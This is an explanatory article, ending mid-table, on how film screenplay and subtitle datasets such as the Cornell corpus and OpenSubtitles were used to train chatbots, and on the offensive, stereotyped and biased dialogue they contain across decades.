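# Offensive and discriminatory content in dialogue datasets taken from old films, and safeguards for chatbots trained on them

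## What is a film dialogue dataset, and what counts as offensive in it?

A film dialogue dataset is a collection of lines from film or television screenplays or subtitles, arranged so that a program can learn to reply. For much of the 2010s, such datasets were a main source of training conversations for chatbots, which are programs that converse in ordinary language. In *Deep Learning Based Chatbot Models*, Csáky (2019) surveyed more than 70 publications and reported that developers usually used film scripts or Twitter-style posts and replies to train chatbots meant to talk about any subject.

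Films contain insults, slurs and stereotypes of women, ethnic minorities and other groups, and some of the datasets go back to 1902. A screenwriter may give such a line to a villain, or to a hero in a period when few people objected to it. The dataset includes the line without that context, so a chatbot can learn it as an ordinary reply. Developers have responded by filtering the training text, checking replies before users see them, and having people choose among possible replies.

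### From screenplay to exchange

*Hollywood Identity Bias Dataset* (Singh, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes the fixed layout of a screenplay. A heading in capitals gives the place and time of each scene, and action lines describe what happens in it. The character's name appears in capitals above each speech, sometimes with a short note in brackets on how to deliver it. A program can therefore discard the headings and descriptions and keep each speech with its speaker.

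The Cornell Movie-Dialogs Corpus is a dataset of this kind that researchers have used widely. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee (2011) built it for the study *Chameleons in imagined conversations*, not for training chatbots. They wanted to know whether film characters echo each other's articles, prepositions and other small words, as people do without noticing in real conversation. They gathered scripts from various websites and matched them, mostly automatically, with entries in the online film database IMDb, which also helped them find duplicates. This left 617 films, each with its genre, release year and cast list, from which they extracted 220,579 exchanges between pairs of characters. They used IMDb's "actor" and "actress" credits to identify the gender of about 3,000 of the roughly 9,000 characters.

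An exchange here means one utterance and the reply to it. If one character says hello, the other asks a question and the first answers it, that makes two exchanges, because the question replies to the greeting and then gets its own reply. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee kept only pairs of characters with at least five exchanges between them, so the corpus leaves out, for example, a passer-by who shouts one insult at the hero and walks off.

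### From subtitle file to training pair

Subtitles offer far more text, but with far less information about it. Most of the material comes from OpenSubtitles.org, where users upload subtitle files. In *OpenSubtitles2016*, Lison and Tiedemann converted a copy of the site's database into a corpus, a body of text in a uniform format. A subtitle file consists of blocks, each with a start and end time. By convention, a block has at most two lines of 40 to 50 characters and stays on screen for one to six seconds. A sentence may run across two blocks, or a block may hold three sentences. Lison and Tiedemann's program therefore used the time gap and punctuation between blocks to estimate whether a sentence continued, then split the text at full stops and similar marks.

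The program also repaired scanning errors. Many uploaders extract subtitles with software that reads the letters off the video image and often confuses "i", "I" and "l". Lison and Tiedemann corrected about nine million words in eleven languages. When they tested the more cautious version of the method on English files that probably contained many such errors, 99% of its corrections were right, but it found only 78% of the errors. Anyone who later searches for rude words with a word list (a fixed list of banned words) can miss some because of the remaining errors, since a search for "idiot" doesn't find "ldiot".

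The English part of the 2016 release had 322,000 files for 106,000 films and television episodes, or about three files per title. OPUS's *OpenSubtitles*, the corpus's public download page, warns that these alternative uploads produce a lot of repeated material. A line from a popular film can therefore appear several times unless the developer keeps only one file per film.

Henderson, Budzianowski and colleagues (2019), in *A Repository of Conversational Datasets*, turned this corpus into chatbot training data by pairing neighbouring lines, with the earlier one as context and the later one as reply. They started with the 441,450,449 lines of the English 2018 release, removed very short and very long lines, along with character names and descriptions of sounds, and obtained 316,891,717 pairs. Tiedemann and Luo (2026), in *OpenSubtitles2024*, present a newer release of the corpus that is twice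 the size of the previous one, with 7.7 million files in 92 languages and language variants. They intend it for machine translation and multilingual language models.

It is often unclear who chose the words in these subtitle files. Lison and Doğruöz note in *Detecting Machine-translated Subtitles in Large Parallel Corpora* that film and television fans, rather than professional subtitlers, typically create them. Some uploaders copy the subtitles from a DVD, some translate an existing subtitle into their own language, and others use an online translation engine. They found an English file for a 1945 Danish film that someone had apparently made from a French subtitle. The French line says that Michael must come back, but the English line has "it" in place of Michael. Uploaders had marked only 4,999 files as machine-translated, a small fraction of the true number.

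The English dialogue attached to an old film may be much newer than the film. An insult in the English text of a 1945 film may have been chosen by a fan who translated the film sixty years later. A translator may also have softened a slur that was in the original.

### Who is speaking?

Subtitle files give the time of each line but usually not its speaker. When two people speak within one subtitle block, professional subtitlers give each a separate line that begins with a hyphen (*What, When, and How*, 2026). The hyphens don't show whether the speaker changes from one block to the next.

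Vinyals and Le (2015), in *A Neural Conversational Model*, got round the problem by assuming that each sentence came from a different character than the one before. They trained a chatbot at Google on 62 million subtitle sentences, using each sentence both as a reply to the previous one and as context for the next. They acknowledged that the data were noisy because the same character may say two sentences in a row.

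In an invented scene, a landlord tells a tenant, "You're late again. You people never pay." The tenant answers, "I paid on Friday. Look at the book." The film then cuts to a hospital, where a nurse says, "He's asleep now." If each sentence is a separate subtitle line, the assumption yields four pairs.

| Context | Reply in the dataset | What happened in the scene |
|---|---|---|
| You're late again. | You people never pay. | The landlord is still talking |
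| You people never pay. | I paid on Friday. | The tenant answers the landlord |
| I paid on Friday. | Look at the book. | The tenant is still talking |
| Look at the book. | He's asleep now. | The nurse speaks in another scene |

Only the second pair is a real exchange. The first does the most harm because it presents a remark against "you people" as a normal answer to somebody who mentions lateness. A screenplay of the same scene would divide it into turns, where a turn is everything one speaker says before another speaks. This would give a single exchange, with the landlord's turn as context and the tenant's turn as the reply. The landlord's remark would then appear only in the context, so no pair would present it as a response.

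Developers knew the assumption was weak but kept using it. Baheti, Ritter and colleagues called it "often violated" in *Generating More Interesting Responses in Neural Conversation Models with Distributional Constraints* (2018), but still trained on 23 million pairs from OpenSubtitles. They tested their chatbot on the Cornell corpus, which has accurate speaker labels. *Non-Autoregressive Neural Dialogue Generation* (2020) relied on the same assumption and also used screenplays for testing. Henderson and colleagues warned of another defect in their own pairs: neighbouring lines may come from different scenes, or even different shows.

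Lison and Bibauw (2017), in *Not All Dialogues are Created Equal*, argued that without marked turns, a chatbot may learn to continue the other person's speech instead of answering it. To identify the speakers, they matched subtitles with the scripts of 1,069 films and 6,398 television episodes. They then kept only pairs from two-person conversations in which the speaker changed, and dropped turns that contained character names or very rare words. This left 95,624 pairs, about 0.1% of the corpus. The figure is so low largely because few subtitles had a matching script and the filters were strict, so it can't be used to estimate how many pairs are false.

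Lison and Bibauw used the clean pairs to train a second model that weighted every pair in the corpus, so that pairs resembling the clean ones counted for more in training. This modestly improved their chatbot's accuracy at picking the true reply from ten candidates, from 44% to 47% on the Cornell corpus and from 52% to 56% on theatre plays. The evaluation by human judges was inconclusive.

The subtitle chatbots of the 2010s had only the text, but speakers can be identified when scripts or video are also available. Wang (2016), in *Automatic Construction of Discourse Corpora for Dialogue Translation*, matched subtitles with scripts and reported 81.79% accuracy for speakers and 98.64% for the boundaries between dialogues. For television dramas, *Reasoning LLM Improves Speaker Recognition in Long-form TV Dramas* (2026) describes an automatic first pass with an estimated accuracy of 90%, which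 people then corrected while watching the video.

### Why developers chose film, and what a model does with it

Film dialogue was plentiful and easy to get. Conversations that people had written and labelled for a particular task were scarce by comparison. Henderson and colleagues compare one such dataset, MultiWOZ, which has 115,424 turns on seven subjects, with their own 317 million subtitle pairs. Anyone could download the subtitles, although OPUS states that it does not own the text and will remove material at the owner's request. Lison and Tiedemann recommended subtitles partly because they include colloquial language and slang. A chatbot needs this informal language to sound natural, but abuse is also expressed in it.

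Csáky objected that film characters do not talk as people do, an argument taken from Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee had pointed out that characters rarely stutter or repeat themselves, and that screenwriters have to advance the plot, reveal character and get laughs. But their results partly support the developers' use of film dialogue. Characters did echo each other's small words, less than Twitter users did but in a broadly similar pattern. Film dialogue seems to be a fair guide to how a reply follows from a remark, but it is a poorer guide to what people normally say, because quarrels make better drama than civil conversation.

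Developers could also have left out older films, since Lison and Tiedemann's corpus records release years. *Conversational Feedback in Scripted versus Spontaneous Dialogues* (2023), a linguistic comparison of film dialogue with real conversation, used only films from 1990 onwards to reflect contemporary language. Vinyals and Le describe much lighter cleaning, in which they removed formatting tags and obvious non-conversation such as web links.

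Vinyals and Le's chatbot illustrates how a model learns to predict the next reply. The model reads the context one word at a time, then produces a reply word by word, basing each word on the context and the reply so far. During training, it computes the probability of the actual reply in the data by multiplying the probabilities of its words: P(reply | context) = P(word 1 | context) × P(word 2 | word 1, context) × …. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise that probability, and repeats this over millions of pairs. When a user types a message, the model composes a reply that it rates as probable after such a message. The calculation does not distinguish kind replies from cruel ones. Vinyals and Le acknowledged that predicting the next step does not capture what people are trying to achieve when they talk. Their subtitle model answered "be a man!" to the instruction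 "be moral!" Other chatbots, including the one Lison and Bibauw tested, select a stored reply instead of composing one, and can return a film line word for word.

### Offence, hate speech, stereotype and bias

People use "offensive" for several kinds of content that call for different methods of detection. The lines in this table are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | Rude, vulgar or insulting wording, whether or not it targets a social group | "You're a damned fool, Harry." |
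| Hate speech | Language that attacks or demeans people for belonging to a group defined by race, religion, gender, sexual orientation or a similar trait | "Foreigners are vermin." |
| Stereotype | An overgeneralised belief about a group | "Women can't read maps." |
| Social bias | Prejudice for or against a person or group because of social identity | "I won't have a woman navigating my ship." |

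The categories overlap. The line about foreigners is hate speech, and it is also insulting and prejudiced. The insult to Harry has nothing to do with any group he belongs to. A word list might catch both lines but would miss the two about women, because they contain no rude words. Those two also differ, since one makes a claim about all women and the other excludes a woman without stating a general belief.

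Singh and colleagues developed such definitions specifically for film. Their dataset contains 35 Hollywood screenplays in which specialists labelled each sentence. By their definitions, a statement about some members of a group can be a fact but becomes a stereotype when "some" is dropped, as in their example about white men who cannot dance. They say a stereotype becomes bias when a speaker turns it into an opinion, but that bias can also arise without a stereotype. They have no separate label for hate speech. Their nearest label, "sensitivity", covers hateful, offensive and abusive text only when it targets someone's identity, so the insult to Harry would not count.

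They define bias by five elements: the speaker, the listener, the target, the category of identity and the reason. In one of their screenplays, Kirsty says to Steve, "She's so damn...English." Kirsty is the speaker, Steve is the listener and the English are the target. The category is race, and the reason is a belief that British people are overly controlled. Removing the mild swear word would not change any of these elements.

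Singh and colleagues also label each bias as explicit or implicit. Explicit bias is stated in the words themselves, while recognising implicit bias requires further knowledge, such as who is speaking or what the wider world is like. One line can have both. For example, a character who says "I don't trust a doctor who can't speak English" is explicitly biased towards English and, in the researchers' reading of the scene, implicitly biased against Spanish. To make these judgements possible, the researchers gave labellers a description of the scene and the two speeches on either side, and recorded the main characters' age, occupation, gender, religion and race.

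Implicit bias broadens the definition considerably. In another screenplay, a senator promises to be franker than any man in his position has been before. This line is labelled as implicit bias about an occupation because people expect politicians to be diplomatic. A remark at a family party that "it" has happened in 2008, meaning the election of Barack Obama, is labelled as racial bias. Both labels are disputable because neither line demeans anyone. Counting biased lines in this sense therefore doesn't measure how many lines are offensive.

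The speaker's identity can also change how a line should be read. The labellers found friends who used racial terms for each other in a friendly way, but the same words from a stranger would not be friendly. Plain subtitle pairs leave out the speaker and the listener, two of the five elements, so nobody can tell whether a line came from a friend or a stranger. When a chatbot repeats a line it has learned, the chatbot becomes the speaker and the user becomes the listener.

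## How do films of different decades speak about women, ethnic groups and other groups?

The evidence mostly supports the idea that old films swear less than modern ones. It only modestly supports the idea that they stereotype more, and mainly for women, because few researchers have measured how film dialogue about other groups has changed.

A film dialogue dataset can reproduce the films' omissions as well as their insults and stereotypes. If no two women in a film talk to each other, a dataset built from it contains no conversations between women. Checking the dataset line by line for offensive content would not reveal this gap. For three decades, Hollywood's own rules kept most swearing out of American films, did little about stereotypes and forced some people off the screen altogether.

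### What the Production Code banned and permitted

In 1930, the big American studios adopted the Production Code, a set of rules they imposed on themselves through their trade association, partly to head off government censorship. According to David P. Hayes in *The Production Code of the Motion Picture Industry (1930-1968)*, they still released numerous films that broke it until mid-1934, when a new office, the Production Code Administration, began to enforce it more firmly. The Code lasted until 1968.

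In *The Motion Picture Production Code of 1930 (Hays Code)*, the Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America (1930) banned "hell", "damn", irreverent uses of "God" and every other vulgar expression. By 1945 the association had added a long list of forbidden words, including "lousy", insults for women such as "broad" and "tart", and three slurs for gay men. Screenwriters could use "damn" only where historical accuracy or a quotation from literature required it.

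The rules on ethnic slurs were much weaker. *The Don'ts and Be Carefuls*, a 1927 list from the Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America, prohibited "willful offense to any nation, race or creed". The 1930 Code protected foreign nations and religious faiths, but had no clause against insulting a race. The 1945 version banned "lousy" and other words outright, but listed ten ethnic slurs separately, including slurs against Black and Jewish people. Administrators could object to these slurs because they offended audiences, particularly abroad.

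The association tightened its Code in 1956, adding incitement of bigotry to the prohibited subjects, the trade paper The Exhibitor (1956) reported. Even then, the Code's text, as printed in the fan magazine Modern Screen (1960), listed the slurs as words that "should be avoided".

No clause of the Code dealt with stereotypes of women, so a character could say that women can't read maps. Characters could also be cruel, as long as "the audience feels sure that evil is wrong and good is right". A film achieves this by punishing the villain or making him repulsive, but a dialogue dataset keeps his lines without that context.

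The Code also kept some relationships off the screen. It forbade any hint of "sex perversion", a term that then covered homosexuality, and sexual relationships between white and Black characters. The Exhibitor reported that the 1956 revision dropped the second ban. While these bans held, an American studio film could not show two men as a couple, or a Black woman and her white husband talking over breakfast. A chatbot trained only on such films would have no examples of conversations between these couples.

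### Did films swear less?

Profanity in film dialogue did decline under the Code. In *The Evolution of Language in Films*, Svenningsson and Injac searched 25 gigabytes of OpenSubtitles files, covering the 1900s to 2018, for words on a profanity list. The share of profanities fell in the 1930s, started to rise only in the 1960s and peaked in the 1990s, when about one word in a hundred was on the list. The share in an average new film was more than double that in the mid-twentieth century.

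They also found a high share in the 1910s and 1920s, but this part of the curve is unreliable. Most films of that time were silent, so their subtitles come from title cards or from whatever a later uploader wrote, and the corpus has few of these films. The word list also contained racial and ethnic terms that are offensive only in some contexts. Svenningsson and Injac point out that "whites" and "blacks" can refer to laundry. Their curve therefore mixes swearing with words about race and cannot track either exactly.

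Teen films were an exception to the rise in profanity. BYU News reports in *BYU Study* that researchers at Brigham Young University counted profanities in the 30 top-grossing teen films of each decade, excluding films with adult ratings. The average fell from 35 per film in the 1980s to 25 in the 1990s and 16 in the 2000s. Male characters spoke 72% of the profanities. The researchers had no firm explanation but suggested that parents and campaigners had put pressure on studios. Since 1968 Hollywood has rated films by audience instead of holding all of them to one standard, so swearing can rise in films for adults while it falls in films for teenagers.

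Violent talk is distinct from rude language, since a character can threaten to kill someone without using a rude word. Gardiner's *New Study Finds That Violent Language in Films Has Increased* describes an analysis of dialogue from more than 166,000 films over five decades, in which talk of committing murder became more common, even outside crime films.

### How often do films mention women?

*Gender bias, social bias, and representation* (Khadilkar, KhudaBukhsh and Mitchell, 2021) is the most detailed study of changing attitudes in film dialogue. It covers 700 films from Hollywood and 700 from Bollywood, the Hindi-language film industry of Mumbai. These are each industry's 100 top-grossing films of each decade from 1950 to 2020. The English subtitles come to about a million lines per industry. The Bollywood subtitles are translations, so some of their wording comes from the translators.

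Their simplest measure is the male pronoun ratio:

male pronoun ratio = 100 × (he + him) / (he + him + she + her)

Each word stands for the number of times it occurs. Suppose a film's subtitles contain "he" 240 times, "him" 60 times, "she" 130 times and "her" 70 times. Male pronouns make up 300 of the 500, so the ratio is 60. A ratio of 50 would mean that characters refer to men and women equally often.

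Khadilkar and colleagues found that both industries still favoured male pronouns in the most recent films, and by similar amounts. The true gap is probably wider than the ratio shows, because the formula counts the possessive "her", as in "her car", but not "his". The ratio also doesn't measure respect, since every "she" lowers it, even when two men are insulting an absent woman.

### Which jobs do films associate with women?

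Khadilkar and colleagues used the word embedding association test to look for stereotypes. A program first reads all the subtitles and gives each word a vector (a long list of numbers), so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and about 0 when the words are unrelated.

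The test compares two lists of twelve occupations. The first includes "captain", "architect", "pilot" and "boss", and the second includes "nurse", "librarian", "nanny" and "housekeeper". For each occupation *w*, the researchers calculated how much closer it lies to male words than to female ones:

g(w) = average cosine of w with {he, man, male} − average cosine of w with {she, woman, female}

They then compared the two lists:

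score = (average g of the first list − average g of the second list) / standard deviation of g over both lists

The standard deviation measures how widely the values of *g* are spread. In an invented example with two occupations in each list, *g* is 0.20 for "captain" and 0.00 for "pilot" in the first list, and −0.10 for "nurse" and 0.10 for "librarian" in the second. The first list averages 0.10 and the second 0.00. The standard deviation of the four values is about 0.11, so the score is (0.10 − 0.00) / 0.11, or about 0.9. A score of 0 means that the two lists are equally close to male words, and a positive score means that the first list is closer.

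In a preprint of the study, Khadilkar and colleagues reported these scores:

| Industry | 1950–69 | 1970–99 | 2000–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bollywood | 0.601 | 0.559 | 0.543 |
| Hollywood | 0.456 | 0.443 | 0.410 |

Both industries' bias scores fell in each period, but only by about a tenth in total over half a century. To check that the method itself was not producing the bias, Khadilkar and colleagues randomly swapped male and female pronouns in the subtitles, and the score dropped to almost zero, as it should. The small differences between periods are less certain, because the choice of films can evidently move the score by more than the whole change since the 1950s. When the researchers compared Hollywood with foreign-language films nominated for Academy Awards, Hollywood scored 0.504, higher than in any of the three periods.

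Genre affected the association between men and high-status jobs far more than a film's age did. Among Hollywood films released after 1990, romances scored 0.079 and action films 0.591. A developer who dropped old films but kept recent action films would keep much of this association.

### Filling in the blank

Khadilkar and colleagues also used BERT, a language model that can predict a missing word in a sentence. They trained separate copies on the subtitles of the oldest and newest periods, then used each to fill in the blank in "A woman should be a ___ by occupation".

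The copy trained on Bollywood films of 1950–69 ranked "prostitute" first and "servant" second. The copy trained on Bollywood films of 2000–20 ranked "doctor" first, though "servant" and "maid" were still in the top five. For old Hollywood films, the top answers after the unhelpful "woman" were "slave", "servant" and "nurse". For recent ones, they were "lawyer", "doctor" and "nurse", with "prostitute" ninth.

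To measure this, the researchers looked up ten-point ratings of how pleasant people find each of the top ten answers, and averaged them. For women the average rose by 23% in Bollywood and 8% in Hollywood. For men it rose by 6% in Bollywood and 16% in Hollywood. Because the Hollywood average rose more for men than for women, the change is hard to read as growing respect for women in particular.

BERT had also trained on a large body of other text before training on any subtitles. At that stage, its top five predictions for a woman's occupation already included "widow" and "slave". Khadilkar and colleagues acknowledge that this earlier training may affect their results. The association test avoids this problem because they built its word vectors from the subtitles alone.

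### Fair skin, sons and dowries

The preference for fair skin barely changed in Bollywood films. Khadilkar and colleagues gave BERT the sentence "A beautiful woman should have ___ skin". Its top prediction was "soft" before training on films and "fair" after training on old or new films from either Bollywood or Hollywood. The margin was sometimes tiny. For recent Bollywood films, "fair" had a probability of 0.082 and "tanned" 0.081. The word vectors are better evidence. "Fair" was among the words closest to "beautiful" in all three Bollywood periods, and the link appeared to be weaker in Hollywood. A line that expresses this preference can sound like a compliment, as when a character praises a bride for her fair skin.

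Other attitudes changed a great deal. About one Bollywood film in ten has a scene about a birth. Boys made up 73.9% of the babies in films from 1950–69 and 76.4% in those from 1970–99, but only 54.5% in those from 2000–20. In older films, the words most closely associated with "dowry", the payment a bride's family makes to the groom's, included "money", "debt" and "jewellery". In recent films they included "refused" and "divorce", which suggests that characters had begun to resist the custom.

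Subtitles can miss a preference for sons when a film shows it only visually. Khadilkar and colleagues describe a wordless scene in *Dhoom 2* (2006) in which a man daydreams about his future family and imagines four children, all boys.

Recent films can also demean women without using offensive words. In *Jab We Met*, a 2007 Bollywood hit, a character says, "A girl who is alone is like an open treasure." The remark presents a woman on her own as something for men to take.

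### Stereotypes in the story

Some stereotypes appear only across a whole story. *The Cinderella Complex* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) analysed thousands of films and books and found that the stories made women's happiness depend on men. A dataset can pass on part of this belief without any single line stating it, if female characters mostly speak about love while male characters talk about their plans.

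Plot summaries show a similar pattern in Bollywood. *Analyzing Gender Stereotyping in Bollywood Movies* (Madaan, Mehta and colleagues, 2018) examined Wikipedia pages for 4,000 Hindi films released from 1970 to 2017. An average summary mentioned male characters about 30 times and female characters about 15 times, and this ratio stayed steady throughout the period. Summaries usually introduced a man by his profession, such as an honest police officer or a famous singer, and a woman by her looks or as somebody's daughter or sister. Wikipedia's editors wrote these descriptions, so some of the stereotyping may be theirs and not the screenwriters'. Madaan and colleagues also found that the share of films centred on a woman was rising.

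Stereotypes in characters' actions are less likely to reach a chatbot than those in their speech, because film dialogue datasets normally leave out scene descriptions. Martinez, Somandepalli and Narayanan (2022), in *Boys don't cry (or kiss or dance)*, analysed these descriptions in 912 film scripts and found systematic gender differences in what characters do.

### Who speaks to whom?

A dataset can contain very little of women's conversation even if its dialogue treats women politely. *You Talkin' to Me?* (Khan, Griffiths and colleagues, 2026) examines 38 screenplays of films from 1972 to 2017. Two students recorded who was speaking, and to whom, for about 4,600 lines of dialogue. The researchers then inferred each character's gender from the first name, and could do this for both the speaker and the person addressed in 2,532 cases.

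| Speaker and listener | All scenes | Scenes with at least as many women speaking as men |
|---|---|---|
| Man to man | 40.2% | 1.6% |
| Man to woman | 26.7% | 41.2% |
| Woman to man | 26.3% | 44.6% |
| Woman to woman | 6.7% | 12.7% |

Men spoke two thirds of these lines and were addressed in two thirds. Men and women spoke to each other about equally often, with 677 lines from men to women and 667 from women to men. The imbalance therefore comes from men talking to other men far more often than women talked to other women. Only about 7% of the lines were spoken by one woman to another.

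Khan and colleagues stress that women mostly address men even in scenes with at least as many women as men. This result is weaker than it looks because those scenes include ones with only one man and one woman, where the woman has nobody else to talk to. Scenes with two or more women would be a fairer test.

In the same study's scenes with four or more speakers, the listener answered the speaker directly 66% of the time when one was a man and the other a woman, and 50.5% of the time when they were of the same gender. A third person was more likely to join in after same-gender lines, most of which were between men. A developer who pairs each line with the next as if it were a reply would therefore get more false pairs from group conversations among men than from exchanges between a man and a woman. This result comes from only 27 scenes.

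Khan and colleagues did not compare decades, but Kagan, Chesney and Fire (2019) did in *Using Data Science to Understand the Film Industry's Gender Gap*. They built networks of characters from subtitles covering 99 years of film and found that men held more central positions in most genres. Doughman and Khreich (2025) report in *Beyond the spotlight* that the same study found a steady increase in female roles. More films also passed the Bechdel test, which requires two named women who talk to each other about something other than a man.

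Despite the increase, women still have fewer lines than men. *Dramatic Conversation Disentanglement* (2023) reports that women speak 30.8% of the lines in its sample of 2011 films, close to the third that Khan and colleagues found. Women's presence on screen shows a similar trend. In *Computational appraisal of gender representativeness in popular movies*, Mazières, Menezes and Roth (2020) used software to detect faces in popular films from more than three decades and found that women were strongly under-represented but that the gap was narrowing.

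Films for children have a gender imbalance of their own. Bamman, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied 224 popular animated films from 1980 to 2025 in *Measuring Gender Representation in Animated Films*. Female characters were about as visible overall as in live-action films. Women and girls were much better represented among human characters than among animals and other non-human characters, which were largely male.

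### Race and ethnicity

*On-Screen Inertia* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of race in Hollywood, examined the casts of 76,815 American films from 1900 to 2024, but not their dialogue. White people held more than 90% of cast positions until 2010 and 88% in the 2020s. The population changed faster than the casts, so white actors have become more over-represented in recent decades. Hispanic actors' share of cast positions has fallen since the 1960s relative to the Hispanic share of the population.

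Ibrahim and colleagues also studied characters credited by job rather than name. Films disproportionately cast Hispanic actors as cleaners and kitchen workers, and Black actors as soldiers and builders. Asian and Pacific Islander actors appeared unusually often in computing jobs. The researchers conclude that these patterns hardly changed after 2000, because each group's share in the ten most common fields changed by an average of only 1.41 percentage points. But when jobs were ranked by how over- or under-represented each racial group was in them, the rankings from before and after 2000 matched only moderately, with a correlation of 0.45, where 1 would mean an identical order. For gender the correlation was 0.96, so stereotypes about men's and women's work have been more stable, although they became less extreme.

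A developer can learn from such figures who was on screen, but not what other characters said about them. A film with an all-white cast may contain no racist lines, or many slurs against people who never appear. None of these large studies counts racial slurs or stereotypes in Hollywood dialogue by decade. Singh and colleagues' specialists labelled racial bias in dialogue, but their 35 screenplays are too few to show a trend. Older Hollywood films plausibly contain more racial stereotypes, given how little the Code did to prevent them, but nobody has yet shown this with decade-by-decade figures.

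Some evidence from Bollywood suggests that dialogue about religious groups has not steadily improved. Khadilkar and colleagues found that the words closest to "Hindu" and "Muslim" were milder in older films than in newer ones, where "ruthless", "shameless" and "traitor" appeared. They also found no mention of three north-eastern Indian states, Arunachal Pradesh, Meghalaya and Mizoram, in 700 films. Many of the surnames that screenwriters gave to doctors belonged to Brahmins, the highest Hindu caste.

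### Sexuality, disability and the oldest films

There is less evidence about sexuality and disability than about other subjects. The University of Southern California's survey of 1,300 popular films, which Khan and colleagues cite, covers LGBTQ and disabled characters, but only from 2007 to 2019. For earlier decades, the Code gives a good idea of what studios had to leave out about gay people, but it had no clause on disability. None of the subtitle studies above measured how characters spoke to or about disabled people.

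The datasets also contain too few of the oldest films to support firm conclusions. *Representation of professions in entertainment media* used OpenSubtitles but excluded everything released before 1950, because the corpus had fewer than 100 titles for each of those years. The study kept 135,998 subtitle files from 1950 to 2017, and the number of titles grew over time. The Cornell Movie-Dialogs Corpus begins in 1927, but it is heavily skewed towards the 2000s, according to *Statistical laws and linguistics differ in naturalistic video and fictional conversations* (2025). Most lines in both collections therefore come from films that never had to satisfy the Code.

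## How much offensive content do the datasets hold, and how reliably can it be measured?

Most lines in film dialogue datasets are harmless. Audits have put the share that is offensive, hateful or biased at between under 1% and about 16%. The estimates differ largely because researchers looked at different films and counted different things. Automatic counts are particularly unreliable. In *Root Cause Analysis of Bias Detection and Classification in Natural Language Processing* (Fernandes, 2022), people checked lines that several programs had flagged in recent subtitles and rejected at least 85% of them.

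### What an automatic count found

In *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*, Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2017) audited the Cornell Movie-Dialogs Corpus and three datasets from the internet. This team, led by Peter Henderson, is not the one that made the 317 million subtitle pairs. They used a classifier, a program that assigns a text to a category, which other researchers had trained on tweets to recognise hate speech and offensive language.

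| Dataset | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Cornell Movie-Dialogs Corpus | 0.66% | 2.28% |
| Twitter conversations | 0.63% | 3.63% |
| Political discussions on Reddit | 2.38% | 4.50% |
| Ubuntu technical support chats | 0.01% | 0.13% |

In the Cornell corpus, the classifier flagged 2,020 of roughly 305,000 lines as hate speech and 6,953 as offensive. By this count, film dialogue is slightly less offensive than Twitter conversations and contains about the same proportion of hate speech. Topic seems to matter more than whether the dialogue is scripted, since the classifier found far more hate speech in political arguments than in either of these sources, and almost none in conversations about fixing computers.

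A second program scored the wording of each dataset for bias, from 0 (unbiased) to 3 (extremely biased). The Cornell corpus had the highest average of the four, at 0.162, but Twitter averaged 0.155, and scores varied far more between lines within each dataset than between the dataset averages. The study's definition of bias also included prejudice about ideas and things, so the score doesn't isolate prejudice against social groups.

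In the Ubuntu corpus, the classifier mistook talk of "killing a process", which means stopping a running program, for hate speech. Peter Henderson and colleagues corrected the figure by removing these false alarms, which were easy to recognise because people in a technical support chat rarely threaten to kill anyone. In a film, "I'll kill him" may be a threat, a joke or an expression of annoyance, and the researchers report no similar correction for the Cornell corpus. They checked samples of the results and thought the programs performed fairly well, but they did not measure how many flagged lines were truly offensive or how many offensive lines the classifier missed. The percentages for film therefore show only how many lines were flagged, and the real rates of offensive content may be well above or below them.

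### What people found

Singh and colleagues avoided this problem by having people read and label every sentence in the screenplays. They chose two annotators with expertise in American history, culture and politics rather than crowd workers, who do small online tasks for small payments. Three experts then checked every label and settled the inconsistencies. In the final labels, 1,181 of the 49,117 sentences (2.4%) were biased.

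This rate measures social bias, much of which is not offensive. The dataset has 976 biased speeches. Of these, 443 involve race or ethnicity, 314 occupation, 174 gender, 143 religion, 89 age and 29 LGBTQ people. Some speeches belong to more than one category. The occupation category includes some very mild remarks. In one screenplay, T'Challa tells Nakia that she would make a great queen if she were not so stubborn, and she answers that she would make a great queen because she is so stubborn. The annotators labelled both lines as occupational bias because each expresses an opinion about what a queen should be like. At the other extreme, a boy in another screenplay calls another boy an antisemitic slur to his face.

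In 2021, von Boguszewski, Moin and colleagues took a different approach in *How Hateful are Movies?* and chose films in which they expected to find a lot of hate speech. They used four films tagged "hate-speech" or "racism" on IMDb and, for contrast, two tagged "friendship". Crowd workers labelled 10,688 subtitles as hateful, offensive or normal, with three workers for each subtitle.

| Film | IMDb tag | Hateful | Offensive |
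|---|---|---|---|
| *Django Unchained* (2012) | Racism | 7% | 5% |
| *BlacKkKlansman* (2018) | Hate speech | 5% | 6% |
| *American History X* (1998) | Racism | 3% | 13% |
| *Pulp Fiction* (1994) | Racism | 1% | 16% |
| *South Park* (1999) | Friendship | 1% | 14% |
| *The Wolf of Wall Street* (2013) | Friendship | 0.1% | 19% |

Overall, 3% of the subtitles were hateful and 13% were offensive. The films about friendship had less hate speech, as the researchers expected, but plenty of offensive language. The two films with the most hate speech had the least offensive language of the six, and also the lowest combined total. A developer who kept the films with the fewest objectionable lines would therefore keep the two with the most hate speech.

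The percentages are too high to apply to films in general because the researchers chose most of the films for their racist themes. They are also weak evidence about old films, since the earliest of the six dates from 1994, about 25 years after Hollywood abandoned the Production Code. *Django Unchained* is set during slavery, but its slurs are a modern screenwriter's version of how people spoke then.

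### How far do people agree?

Human labels are only useful if different people would choose roughly the same ones. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two annotators agree with how often they would agree by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance is important when annotators are looking for something rare. Suppose two annotators each mark 24 of 1,000 sentences as biased, which is the rate in Singh and colleagues' dataset. Even if they picked the sentences at random, they would agree on about 95% of the 1,000, because both would leave most sentences unmarked.

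Now suppose that they read the sentences properly, and that 17 of the 24 sentences each of them marks are the same. They agree on these 17 and on the 969 that neither marked, or 98.6% of all sentences. Kappa is (0.986 − 0.953) / (1 − 0.953), or about 0.70, which is close to the 0.71 that Singh and colleagues report for bias. The last column of this table applies the same calculation to their other main labels, assuming that each label is equally rare.

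| Label | Kappa | Sentences in common, if each annotator marks 24 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.71 | About 17 |
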